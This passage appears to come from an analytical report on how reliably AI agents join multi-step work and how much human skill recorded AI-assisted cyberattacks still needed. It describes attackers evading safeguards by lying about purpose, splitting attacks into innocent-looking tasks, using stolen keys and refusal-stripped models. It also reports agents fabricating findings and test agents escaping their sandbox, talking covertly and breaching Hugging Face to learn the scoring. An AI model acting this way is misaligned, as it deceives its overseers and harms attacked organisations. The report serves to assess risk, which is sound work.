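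### Whether the failure rate is constant

Ord offered the constant rate as a rough regularity and did not know if it would hold for other sets of tasks. People already seemed not to fit it. Their success rate was about 50 percent on tasks of an hour and a half and should have fallen to about 6 percent on 12-hour tasks, but it was still above 20 percent. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. But averaging people of different ability would produce the same pattern even if none of them corrected any mistakes.

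Zhao reports that by 2026 Ord had changed position and concluded that agents' failure rates probably decline as a task goes on. If so, an agent that survived the early steps of a long job would be fairly unlikely to fail later. Zhao shows that the curves cannot establish this, because each task in METR's suite has a single length, so the curves compare different tasks at different lengths. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce exactly the curve that seems to show a declining rate, even if the failure rate within each task is constant or rises towards the end.

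Zhao therefore compared a model's performance on the same steps in a short task and a long one. At each step, the model multiplied a number by one coefficient, added another, and carried the result into the next step. The short task had 24 steps, and the long one had the same 24 followed by 24 more. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, made eight attempts at each version of 100 problems. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when the task continued. If the errors are spread evenly over those 24 steps, the error rate per step was about 0.6 percent in the short version and 1.4 percent in the long one.

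The second half of the long task also went much worse than the first. If both halves had been equally hard, the chance of completing all 48 steps would have been about the square of the chance of completing 24. The actual rate was 50 percentage points lower. A larger model, gpt-oss-20b, showed the same two effects at 48 and 96 steps.

Most of the loss on the early steps came from the amount of material in the prompt. In a version that separated the causes, Qwen3-8B lost 11.5 points when the lists of coefficients were twice as long and only 1.3 points when it was asked for more steps. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists explained about half of the loss. Both models are small and the task is artificial, but the result is relevant to a composer, which has to read every answer, while each answering model reads one question.

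### Long chains that models have completed

Sinha and colleagues isolated the same problem by giving models the plan and all the knowledge needed for a long task, so the models only had to carry it out. They conclude that models fail at longer versions of simple tasks because they make mistakes in execution, not because they can't reason. Models were also more likely to err when their earlier errors remained in the context, and larger models were no less prone to this. Letting models think before answering reduced the effect and allowed them to complete much longer tasks.

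In the simple chain, the first uncorrected error already ruins the job, so this tendency doesn't change the 36 percent. It does affect retries, because if the program leaves the failed attempt in the model's context, the next attempt is less likely to succeed. Clearing the failed attempt avoids that but also removes any clue about what went wrong.

Meyerson and colleagues (2025) went furthest with checking and repetition in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Leading models working alone had succeeded with up to five or six disks, which take 31 or 63 moves, but failed almost every time with more. To have a 50% chance of finishing the 20-disk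 puzzle, a model could make no more than about one mistake in 1.5 million moves. The system completed it without an error by splitting the work into tiny steps and deciding each one by a vote across repeated attempts.

Voting reduces errors because a single wrong attempt can be outvoted. If three independent attempts are each right 99 percent of the time, the majority is wrong about three times in 10,000. Meyerson and colleagues accept that a short program could solve the puzzle, since the best method is well known. They treat the puzzle as a testbed for techniques that longer jobs will need.

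The puzzle result is impressive evidence that an unreliable model can be part of a reliable program. It is much weaker evidence that such a program can join open-ended answers, because of three features of the puzzle. First, each position has one best move, so attempts can be compared by checking whether they match, whereas two good designs for a robot may differ in every part, and a vote couldn't choose between them. Second, the position on the board contains everything the next move depends on, so the model doesn't need to remember earlier moves. Third, the rule for solving the puzzle is a complete plan, so the model doesn't have to notice missing steps.

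Some joining breaks down into checkable steps. A program can test whether two files use the same date format, or whether a 12-volt motor has a 12-volt supply. It is much harder to write a check for whether the builder's three questions were the right ones. The chain formulas apply to the checkable steps. GPT-5-mini scored 68 percent on DecompBench, where tasks had six parts on average. A chain of six steps would give that score if each step succeeded about 94 percent of the time. In that test, another model had already made the plan.

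### Results that no program can test

Some work cannot be checked quickly. The only fast way to judge the merit of a research plan, for example, is to get another opinion. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, gave models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. When Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

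To see what such a judge is worth, suppose it is equally accurate about good work and bad work, and use it as the checker for the 20-step job with unlimited retries. A judge who is right 77 percent of the time raises the success rate from 36 to 73 percent. One who is right 60 percent of the time raises it to 50 percent. A judge at chance leaves it at 36 percent and doubles the work. (Comparing two proposals isn't the same as approving one step, so these figures are only a rough guide.)

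METR's newest tests include tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In June, when METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release, the model solved software tasks that no public model had solved. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information to put first.

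Training may explain part of the difference. Developers improve models by rewarding them for correct results, which is easiest when a program can check the results. Epoch AI found that recent progress had accelerated on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warned that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the gap can change.

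Laboratory work also requires manual skill, but *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology problems that they could complete at a computer. Access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The paper calls this 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio, and the ratio of the two accuracy rates is about 3.4. The largest gain was on a coding task, where the average score rose from 0.17 to 0.78. The one exception was a test with long written answers, where novices with models scored 0.53 and those without scored 0.58, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

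Scoring well on a computer-based test does not show that a person can do the same work in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) argues that benchmarks leave out hands-on skill and practical knowledge that is hard to put into words. The researchers therefore ran a randomized trial in which people with little laboratory experience carried out five tasks themselves, and independent judges decided whether each task had succeeded.

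### Why better orchestrators gain less from slow feedback

A better orchestrator improves a job partly by trying things and reacting to the results, so it is limited by how often results arrive. Suppose each attempt has a 10 percent chance of working and a perfect test shows whether it did. A program that tests 100 versions of some code in an afternoon will almost certainly find one that works. A plant breeder who gets one result each summer has a 27 percent chance of success after three summers. An orchestrator whose ideas work 20 percent of the time would raise that to 49 percent. That gain has to come from better first guesses, which depend on the kind of judgment that agents lacked on METR's open-ended tasks.

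Physical steps also limit how often the whole job can succeed. Suppose an orchestrator handles ten steps of a 20-step job and a beginner does the other ten by hand, succeeding at each 90 percent of the time. If the orchestrator gets 95 percent of its steps right, the whole job succeeds 21 percent of the time. If it gets 99.9 percent right, the job succeeds about 35 percent of the time, which is also the limit for a perfect orchestrator. If the orchestrator handled all 20 steps, the same improvement would raise the job's success rate from 36 to 98 percent.

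The orchestrator can raise this limit by giving the beginner clearer instructions or fewer manual steps. It can also ask for a photograph or a reading after each step, but it then relies on the beginner to notice what matters and report it correctly. The cause of a physical failure is also often hard to identify. If only the finished product can be tested, the fault may be in any of 20 steps, and finding it can take several more slow and expensive attempts.

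### Which gains in capability matter most

The same arithmetic can compare the abilities a composer needs. Assume a 20-step job in which each step goes wrong 5 percent of the time, and two of those five points come from the amount of material the model has to keep track of. The program catches 60 percent of its errors and manages to repair 60 percent of those it catches. In one job in five, something necessary is missing and the program never notices. With e as the error rate, c as the share caught, r as the share of those repaired and m as the chance of an unnoticed gap, the job succeeds with probability

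(1 − m) × (1 − e(1 − cr))²⁰

Each row of the table halves one weakness and leaves the others unchanged. The middle column assumes the work is hard to test, so the program catches only 10 percent of its errors. The last column assumes the program again catches 60 percent of its errors but has an error rate of only 1 percent, with the same share of errors due to memory.

| Weakness halved | 95% steps, testable | 95% steps, hard to test | 99% steps, testable |
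|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 31% | 70% |
| All step errors | 58% | 50% | 75% |
| Errors the program misses | 47% | 40% | 72% |
| Errors due to memory | 48% | 37% | 72% |
| Gaps the program doesn't notice | 47% | 34% | 79% |
| Failed repairs | 47% | 31% | 72% |

For a composer that gets 95 percent of its steps right, step accuracy matters most by a wide margin, and error detection is second overall. Error detection adds more when the work is hard to test, but it is also hardest to improve there, because the obstacle may be the lack of any test rather than the model's ability. Memory over long work is a close third. Zhao's experiment suggests it may deserve a higher rank, because the longer version of that task more than doubled the error rate on identical steps.

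Noticing a missing answer ranks fourth and recovery ranks last. Recovery helps very little without detection, because a program can't repair an error it hasn't found. Where testing works, detection and recovery reinforce each other, and halving the weaknesses in both raises the figure in the first column from 42 to 56 percent, almost as much as halving all step errors does.

When each step is 99 percent reliable, noticing a missing answer becomes the most valuable gain, because the steps rarely fail but the gaps in the plan remain. The inputs are invented, and different ones would change the middle of the ranking. The change at the top is less sensitive to them, because carrying out the plan more accurately can't supply something the plan left out.

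There is little direct evidence on how well models notice such gaps. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues saw agents struggle when they lacked clear feedback or had to find relevant information themselves. The models they tested are now old, but Claude Mythos 5's poor choices about which information to prioritize suggest that the weakness had not disappeared by June 2026.

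## How much human skill recorded attacks still needed

Since late 2025, companies and researchers have published detailed records of attacks in which AI agents did much of the work. Many of these records show who set the goal, who planned the work and put the pieces together, and who checked and repaired the result. All of the attacks were computer intrusions, where fast feedback makes automated checking easier.

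Only some of these operations were decomposition attacks. In others, the operator gave a whole goal to an agent that did not refuse it. Either way, software may join the parts of the task, which would otherwise take a skilled person.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

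The attackers chose the targets and built a scaffold around Claude, mostly from ordinary security-testing tools. They lied to Claude about their purpose and had the scaffold divide each attack into tasks that looked legitimate in isolation. This was a decomposition attack with an automated composer. Anthropic describes Claude in one passage as the orchestrator that divides the work, but in another it says the attackers' own software tracks progress, moves the attack from one phase to the next and gathers the results. If the second description is more accurate, the people who wrote that software supplied some of the skill needed to join the pieces.

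Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, based on the pace, volume and pattern of requests. It doesn't define a unit of tactical work, so a reader can't tell whether a routine scan counts as much as a successful break-in. In a shorter announcement with the same title, Anthropic makes a broader claim by applying the figure to the whole campaign. In both documents, the figure appears to leave out the work of building the scaffold.

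Two timelines in the full report show how people and Claude divided the work. In the first, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to use it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the plan. In the second, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes deciding what to keep. People contributed about 4 or 5 percent of the time in these examples. Anthropic puts the human share of total effort at 10 to 20 percent, which must include other work or measure something besides time.

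People stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign. They decided when to move from scouting targets to attacking them, whether to use stolen passwords to gain further access, and which data to take. The number of decisions is weak evidence of how hard they were, since anyone can approve every recommendation but recognising a bad one may take years of experience.

Some recommendations rested on false reports, because Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to validate its results carefully, and Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A program can detect a bad password by trying it, but someone has to know something about the target to notice that a supposedly secret document is public.

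Outside critics questioned how autonomous the campaign had been. Forrester, a technology research firm, welcomed the disclosure in *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act* but judged the attack not quite autonomous or fully agentic. Independent security researchers had found agents fairly ineffective at automating attacks and considered conventional methods at least as dangerous. A day after publication, Anthropic corrected its claim that Claude had made thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

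The campaign is good evidence that a scaffold can combine the results of many small tasks in a real intrusion. Because the group behind it was professional and well funded, the campaign is poor evidence of what unskilled attackers could do.

### What attackers' own logs show

Logs of what an operator typed and what the agent did in response are better evidence about skill. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, collected many such logs from machines that attackers had used. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (August 2026) reports that Talos found skilled hackers benefited greatly, while novices struggled to get beyond making tools. Talos similarly concludes that an operator's existing skill largely determines what AI can do for them.

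One operator with little understanding of programming got an AI model to write software for flooding websites with traffic. The operator got the first version fairly easily but could not fix its faults alone. The model objected more strongly with each request as the purpose became clear, so the operator had to persuade it again for every repair.

Another operator ran a platform for sending bulk email. Talos rates the operator as intermediate to advanced at running mail systems but only novice to intermediate at software development. The operator often typed little more than a desired outcome and left the AI to inspect the server, make the changes and test them. A standard check for verifying an email's sender failed throughout the recorded period, and much of the AI's work was repairing problems that its earlier changes had caused.

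The AI did the building and most of the repairs, but the operator's knowledge of email still mattered. When a report listed all 2,050 messages sent as delivered, the operator thought this implausible and told the AI to investigate. The results were wrong, and someone who knew nothing about email might have accepted them.

A French-speaking operator used AI to turn public research on a known software flaw into a system for collecting passwords and source code. Talos considers this person an intermediate operator and a novice-to-intermediate developer. The system had inaccurate labels, fragile checks and features that did not work as described, but it still collected data from 54 of the 9,180 machines on its list, or about 0.6 percent.

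An attacker who will accept any victim can try thousands of targets, and so can succeed even if the person or AI agent reassembling the task is unreliable. This doesn't work for an attacker who needs to get into one particular organisation. Large victim counts are therefore weaker evidence of integration skill than they seem, especially when nobody reports how many attempts failed.

Agents also did a lot of work that achieved nothing. An agent working for a Brazilian Portuguese-speaking operator, whom Talos rates as a junior-to-intermediate security tester, issued more than 500 commands and tried about 1.9 million passwords on one site without a successful login. An agent working for a Chinese-speaking operator took more than 4,200 actions. It found a way to watch recordings from private camera services, as the operator wanted, but failed to take over the server when asked.

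### A novice and 14 companies

The strongest evidence of a low-skilled attacker comes from the research group OALABS, which recovered more than 1,000 sessions of Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from a server that an attacker had taken over. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that the attacker often gave vague, low-skill prompts and let Claude fill in the gaps. Claude looked for exposed services, identified possible weaknesses, wrote the code to exploit them, confirmed that it had access and collected passwords.

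There is unusually direct evidence that this attacker was inexperienced. BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* describes instructions that were only a few words long and full of typos. The attacker had also asked the same Claude agent to edit a résumé containing their full name and location. TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* places the attacker in Addis Ababa.

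Here the agents planned the attack, combined the results and checked that they had access, so the novice apparently needed very little integration skill to break in. The agents were general-purpose coding tools, though their makers had put a great deal of professional skill into them. Because the agents received whole goals, there were few separate answers to reassemble.

This can be reconciled with Talos's view that novices get poor results. Talos's novices were mostly trying to build tools and keep them working, whereas an intruder who wants a company's data may need the code to work only once. The résumé also suggests that the agents did not make up for every gap in the attacker's judgement, such as carelessness about being caught.

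The published accounts omit how many companies the attacker tried and how well protected the 14 were. BGR also reports an attempt to steal $4 million in cryptocurrency. The evidence for automation is much better for getting into a system than for profiting from it.

### One operator with 12 or 44 agents

Some operators have directed whole teams of agents. Trend Micro's *ARTEXだけではない* ("Not only ARTEX", 2026) examines three groups of servers that attackers used against Japan. ARTEX is another AI tool for testing security. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) gives the findings in English.

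The operator of the first group used CyberStrikeAI, a free platform that divided the work among 44 agents and ran the whole process, from finding targets to writing reports. Over a short period in October 2026, it tested at least 19 organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan, and wrote a report on each in the same format. Trend Micro calls this "validation activity", so the organisations were not necessarily broken into.

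On the second group of servers, a person led a 24-day operation and used a language model to speed up planning and write tools. The operation stole land records, passwords and email from a server that still had its default login details. On the third group, an experienced operator used AI only to write tools and ran at least six campaigns between January and October. The best-documented theft came from a human-led operation, while the most automated operation has no reported theft. But the automated operation was recent and brief, so this comparison is not enough to determine which approach works better.

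*BOSSAI*, published by the security company Acronis in November 2026, describes one operator in Taiwan who ran 12 agents with overlapping roles. The agents targeted hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. Acronis confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services, including the theft of medical data.

This operation divided work between models with safeguards and models without them, much as Jones and colleagues had imagined in 2024. Commercial models helped build the infrastructure but repeatedly refused to look for weaknesses or exploit them. Chinese commercial models also refused, and their replies included lectures on the law. The operator therefore used local models with their refusals removed for the attacks. These models were less capable and had too little computing power.

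The results support the argument that an attacker may have to give the most important work to a weak model. Agents made frequent mistakes, invented findings and produced more data than one person could handle. The operator had told them to work independently and not ask for help, and they sometimes drifted from the task. They skipped a military base in Honduras as outside their assignment, though the operator might well have wanted it.

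Automation also moved some of the skilled work elsewhere. A novice could not easily have built a system of 12 cooperating agents, and reviewing thousands of doubtful findings also takes skill. An agent that produces findings faster than its operator can judge them may even increase the need for a competent reviewer.

Two other campaigns from 2026 were larger. In one, described in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026), a hacker released agents on more than 1,200 websites from 25 September and did no further work on the attack. The agents breached about 100 companies, around 8 percent, and the model use cost roughly $5,000. This is strong evidence that agents can join the steps of an attack without supervision, but the account does not establish how skilled the hacker was or how much they prepared beforehand.

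In July, an operator used up to eight AI agents to attack Taiwan's government. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reports that the agents mapped 21 connected systems, compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records in about four days. According to the news site OODA Loop, the agents also evaluated their attacks and improved later ones. Dream, which investigated the attack, called it near-autonomous. Taiwan's digital ministry said it combined manual work and agents, according to the software company Codekeeper. Codekeeper also quotes Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep, who pointed out that someone still chose the target and the objective.

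### Anthropic's cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases only partly support one of the report's headings, "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers".

Anthropic describes some criminals it suspects were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. These operators often gave agents a general goal and let them study the victim's systems, write programs and keep trying until the task was complete. The operators frequently did not understand the systems they had entered. In one operation, agents did nearly all the work of stealing login data from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. But Anthropic also describes several of these operators as advanced, so they could be unfamiliar with a particular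 system without being novices.

A lone French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14. The activist used agents for reconnaissance, reviewing code and checking other models' findings, and built a search engine for the stolen data. Anthropic says AI closed the gap between a low-level activist and an advanced attacker in this case. The activist also built custom tools and exploited a previously undocumented flaw with Claude's help, and it is hard to know how much of this the activist could have done without it.

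Another group included two university students in China who were studying computing, one of whom had interned at a security company. The group's lead agent divided work among many other agents and kept a record between sessions. The agents searched for flaws in security products and repeatedly tested and revised the code that exploited them. The operators mainly developed the system, used its results and took part in the intrusions.

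When security products detected the attackers' software in a Russian espionage operation, agents could make routine repairs without a person involved in each one. People made every targeting decision and repaired the plan by changing the agents' instructions when the process needed improvement. Checking each step helps least with that second kind of repair.

A Russian-speaking criminal's campaign shows how much a specific goal matters. After finding one successful approach, the criminal reused it with small changes against about 30 AI companies in about four days. The criminal also tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model and failed every time.

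Anthropic adds that people still selected targets, reviewed results and decided how to make money from them. It also notes that a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins, so more autonomy does not necessarily mean more harm.

### Who did the work

In the table, "not reported" means that the published accounts do not establish the point.

| Case | Who chose the goal | Who planned and joined | Who checked and repaired | Operator's skill | Result | Reported by |
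|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage, 2025 | People | Claude and custom software | Claude tested; people validated; repairs not reported | Professional | A handful of about 30 targets | Anthropic |
| Bulk email platform | Operator | AI, with some of the operator's ideas | Operator noticed bad results; AI repaired | Strong in email, weak in programming | Ran with persistent faults | Cisco Talos |
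| Password collection | Operator | Operator and AI-written tools | Tools checked access; repairs not reported | Intermediate | Data from 54 machines | Cisco Talos |
| Novice with coding agents | Operator, vaguely | Agents | Agents checked access; repairs not reported | Low | At least 14 companies breached | OALABS, in Help Net Security |
| CyberStrikeAI in Japan | Not reported | Platform with 44 agents | Platform checked; repairs not reported | Not reported | At least 19 organisations tested | Trend Micro, in The Hacker News |
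| BOSSAI | Operator | 12 agents | Agents, with errors left for the operator | Able to build a complex system | Universities and emergency services breached | Acronis |
| Taiwan's government | Operator | Up to eight agents, plus manual work | Agents improved attacks; human share not reported | Not reported | 85 accounts compromised | Dream, in OODA Loop |
| Attack on 1,200 websites | Operator | Agents | Not reported | Not reported | About 100 companies breached | Reuters, in Forlini |
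| Lone activist | Operator | Operator and agents | Both | Able to build custom tools | At least 14 of 42 targets | Anthropic |

Only one row combines a clearly low-skilled operator with agents that did nearly all the work. A person chose the goal in every row where the accounts identify who chose it. Information about repair is missing most often, because most accounts describe what the agents achieved but give little detail about who stepped in when they failed.

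### Skill removed and skill packaged

An unskilled attacker can succeed either because agents no longer need an expert or because an expert has already put the necessary skill into a program. Suppose a programmer writes lending software that a hundred village libraries install. None of the librarians needs to program, but the software still depends on the programmer's skill. If one library keeps its records in an unusual format, the software fails there and the librarian can't fix it. An agent that could study the records and adapt the software would remove the need for a programmer at that library too.

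A simple formula separates the two effects. If experts spend B hours building a scaffold, N attacks use it, and each attack needs another u hours of expert work, the average expert time per attack is

B/N + u

Suppose building a scaffold takes 500 expert hours (B) and each attack that uses it takes two more (u). A group that builds the scaffold for a single attack needs 502 expert hours. If a thousand attacks share the scaffold, the average falls to two and a half hours per attack. Only half an hour of that is building time, but every attacker still needs two hours of an expert's time. Only more capable agents, or a scaffold that handles more situations, can reduce u.

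Reuse of scaffolds clearly increased in 2026. The 2025 espionage group had to build its own. By September 2026, anyone could download public systems with much of the same design, such as PentAGI, and Anthropic found several operations running on these systems or versions of them.

CyberStrikeAI was also built and used by different people. A Chinese developer published it, and an attacker used it in a campaign that Cyberwarzone, a security news site, describes as far beyond the attacker's own skill level. TechNadu's *CyberStrikeAI Deployed in Over 600 FortiGate Attacks Targeting 55 Countries* gives the scale of the campaign, which targeted a common brand of firewall. The attacker relied on weak passwords and exposed login pages and did not need a newly discovered flaw.

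The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026) suggests that ready-made AI tools such as ARTEX have spread widely. Investigators found about 1,000 suspicious servers from October onwards, most of them hosting such tools. JPCERT/CC, Japan's coordination centre for computer emergencies, was tracking 600 to 700 of them. These counts don't measure how many attacks succeeded or how many operators were involved, since one operator may run many servers.

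A package can also hide the purpose of an attack from the models inside it. Talos describes Hephaestus, a toolkit whose builders wrote 15 playbooks and gave narrow roles to more than a dozen agents, none of which had the full objective. The toolkit could run from reconnaissance to lasting access without a person, and its operators compromised several victims, mostly in Southeast Asia. It is a decomposition attack in which the builders planned the work and designed in advance how to combine the results. Anyone who obtained the toolkit could use the builders' skill against similar targets, but probably not for a very different goal.

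The recorded cases suggest that u can be close to zero for poorly protected targets, at least when the attacker does not care which ones fall. Many victims had default passwords, exposed services or other familiar weaknesses, and Trend Micro's researchers wrote that the work still consists of looking for targets that are easy to enter. u appears to be larger when the operator wants a specific result, has to maintain a system, or must rely on weak models.

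Some of this success is also not uplift from AI, because unskilled attackers could download automated scanners and attack programs long before language models existed. To measure what agents add, researchers would have to give some novices these older tools and others AI agents, then have both groups attack the same practice networks. Adding a group of experts with agents would show how much skill still matters. Researchers can't make these comparisons from any of the incident reports.

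### What account bans achieved

Anthropic took about ten days to map the 2025 campaign. It banned accounts as it identified them and notified victims and authorities. It also disrupted the operations described in its September 2026 report. A ban removes the attacker's access to a strong model, and the investigation behind it can help victims respond. But Anthropic can see only what happens on Claude, so a ban does not show that the attack ended.

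Attackers also got access with stolen customer keys, the codes that let a program use Claude at the key owner's expense. Some ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks, and the lone activist worked for a month entirely on stolen keys. Requests made with a stolen key appear to come from a legitimate customer, which also makes monitoring by user less effective.

Other attackers switched models. When a commercial model refused to help a Spanish-speaking operator attack applications on the messaging service Telegram, the operator turned to a model without such restrictions, which worked quickly and effectively. The operator of BOSSAI got much worse results from switching. The effect of a ban depends on how good the replacement is, so bans should become less effective as models that anyone can download improve.

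### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. No outside attacker ran the operation, and nobody told the agents to attack the company. The incident is therefore much more relevant to whether many agents can coordinate an intrusion without human direction than to what an unskilled criminal can do.

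METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

According to Talos, the agents escaped their restricted environment, found several weaknesses and combined them to reach Hugging Face's working systems. *The Great Escape* (Fetterman, 2026), a separate Talos analysis, describes agents dividing work, sharing results and adapting when something blocked them. These are the jobs of an orchestrator and a composer, and here agents did them instead of people.

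Still, the agents had advantages that a typical attacker lacks. OpenAI had relaxed their safeguards for the test and supplied the computing power to run hundreds of them at once. Fetterman notes that running agents in parallel is expensive, and quotes an OpenAI researcher's example in which four agents finish in half the time at twice the cost.

The agents also had access to their goal and could communicate it to one another, unlike the answering models in a decomposition attack. The break-in shows that agents can coordinate when they share a goal, but it is little evidence that they could do so if the goal were hidden from most of them.

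### Which attacks get reported

Researchers usually learn the details of an operation because someone was careless. Talos read logs that attackers had left behind, and Trend Micro examined servers that attackers had left exposed. According to Paubox, an email security company, the account of the attack on Taiwan's government is based on a recovered archive of 1,395 files. Careful attackers are less likely to leave such evidence, so novices may be overrepresented in these reports.

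Successful attacks are also easier to notice than failed ones. Suppose 1,000 novices try to use agents for a break-in and 20 succeed. If investigators learn of half the successes and 1 percent of the failures, they will see ten successes and about ten failures. They might conclude that novices succeed half the time, when the true rate is 2 percent. Anthropic says it selected notable and novel cases, which makes its report even less useful for estimating the success rate.

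The bias can also be in the opposite direction. Companies that provide models see only the attackers who use their services, and a skilled group running its own models may leave no record with any of them. The reports may therefore omit the most capable automated operations.

Most of the investigators have something to sell. Cisco, Trend Micro and Acronis offer security products, and Dream sells AI to governments. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its models are powerful and that it can catch people who misuse them. The radio station WDBO noted that Anthropic was also planning to sell shares to the public when it published the September report.

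These interests are a better reason to doubt labels such as "near-autonomous" than to dismiss the records of attacks. That label can describe very different amounts of human work, and Taiwan's ministry confirmed the attack on its government but described a larger human role than the label implies. A log of commands is harder to exaggerate, particularly if other researchers can examine it. The 1,000 sessions that OALABS recovered come from only one attacker, but they are better evidence of how much skill was needed than any vendor's estimate of how much of an attack was automated.

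## Forecasts of when joining will no longer need human skill

In 2026 a novice using coding agents broke into at least 14 companies, so attacking some poorly protected targets no longer requires human skill. A useful forecast must specify the next kind of task, how often an agent must succeed at it, and when an attacker could get a model good enough to run that agent, but few published predictions are that specific.

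### How the 2024 predictions turned out

Jones and colleagues expected misuse through combined models to grow as both the strong and the weak model improved. Their results supported this only loosely. On the flawed-program task, four of the five weak models did best when paired with Claude 3 Opus, but three of the five did slightly worse with the mid-sized Sonnet than with the smaller Haiku, by margins small enough to be chance.

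The prediction about strong models holds when refusals stay roughly constant. Liao and colleagues kept the composer the same and found that larger answering models from the same family tended to give more useful results. But newer models often also refuse more. The biology attack was less successful when GPT-5 answered than when GPT-4o did, and the larger agents completed fewer of DecompBench's divided tasks than the smaller ones.

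Later work supports the prediction about total success for weak models. Total success on the biology questions rose sharply when larger open-weight models replaced Qwen2.5-7B. But GPT-5's answers helped the large models that seldom refused less than they helped the small one. Jones and colleagues thought combinations would matter more over time, and their prediction did not account for a weak model becoming good enough to work alone.

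They also expected further misuse from a weak model that acts as a general agent and calls a strong one repeatedly. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues showed that this can work in 2026, when they built an attack in which a weak orchestrator directs stronger agents. No one has tested how much the repeated calls add compared with sending the same strong model a single batch of questions.

Another suggestion was to use reinforcement learning to train the weak model to exploit the strong one. The closest test is Brown and colleagues' splitter, which learned from worked examples instead. Developers already use reinforcement learning to train orchestrators for ordinary work, but how much this training would help in an attack is unknown.

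Jones and colleagues argued that people could still misuse combinations of models if jailbreaking became difficult or impossible. Some models may be starting to reach that point. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, but failed against Anthropic's Claude models with safeguards. Attackers in the recorded cases mostly had easier options than combining models, such as lying about their purpose, using stolen keys or switching to a less guarded model.

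### Warnings and dated estimates

Most official statements on the subject are warnings without dates. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads the warning as an admission that governments can no longer keep these AI abilities from malicious users. That may be right, but nobody could score it as a forecast, because it doesn't specify a task or a success rate.

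In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisited an earlier view after a run of serious vulnerability disclosures that some people called "Black October". Lambert treats that month as when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. A rise in disclosures is ambiguous evidence about attackers' skill, because defenders with good models also find and disclose more flaws.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI concluded that defenders had a short time to prepare before the abilities of the best closed models became available without the same safeguards.

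Claude Mythos Preview, which made one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, appeared in April 2026. A gap of four to seven months implies an open-weight equivalent between August and November. AISI cautioned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat that jump, so these dates are an inference, but they turned out about right. In September, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, rated it slightly lower, at 160 on a cybersecurity index against 165 for Mythos Preview. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that an open-weight model from November matched a closed one from June on three new simulated networks.

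Estimates of the pace have been less stable. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber task a model could finish with 80 percent reliability doubled every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and two models released that spring beat even the faster trend. For a task eight times too long for current models, or three doublings away, the revision cut the projected wait from two years to 14 months.

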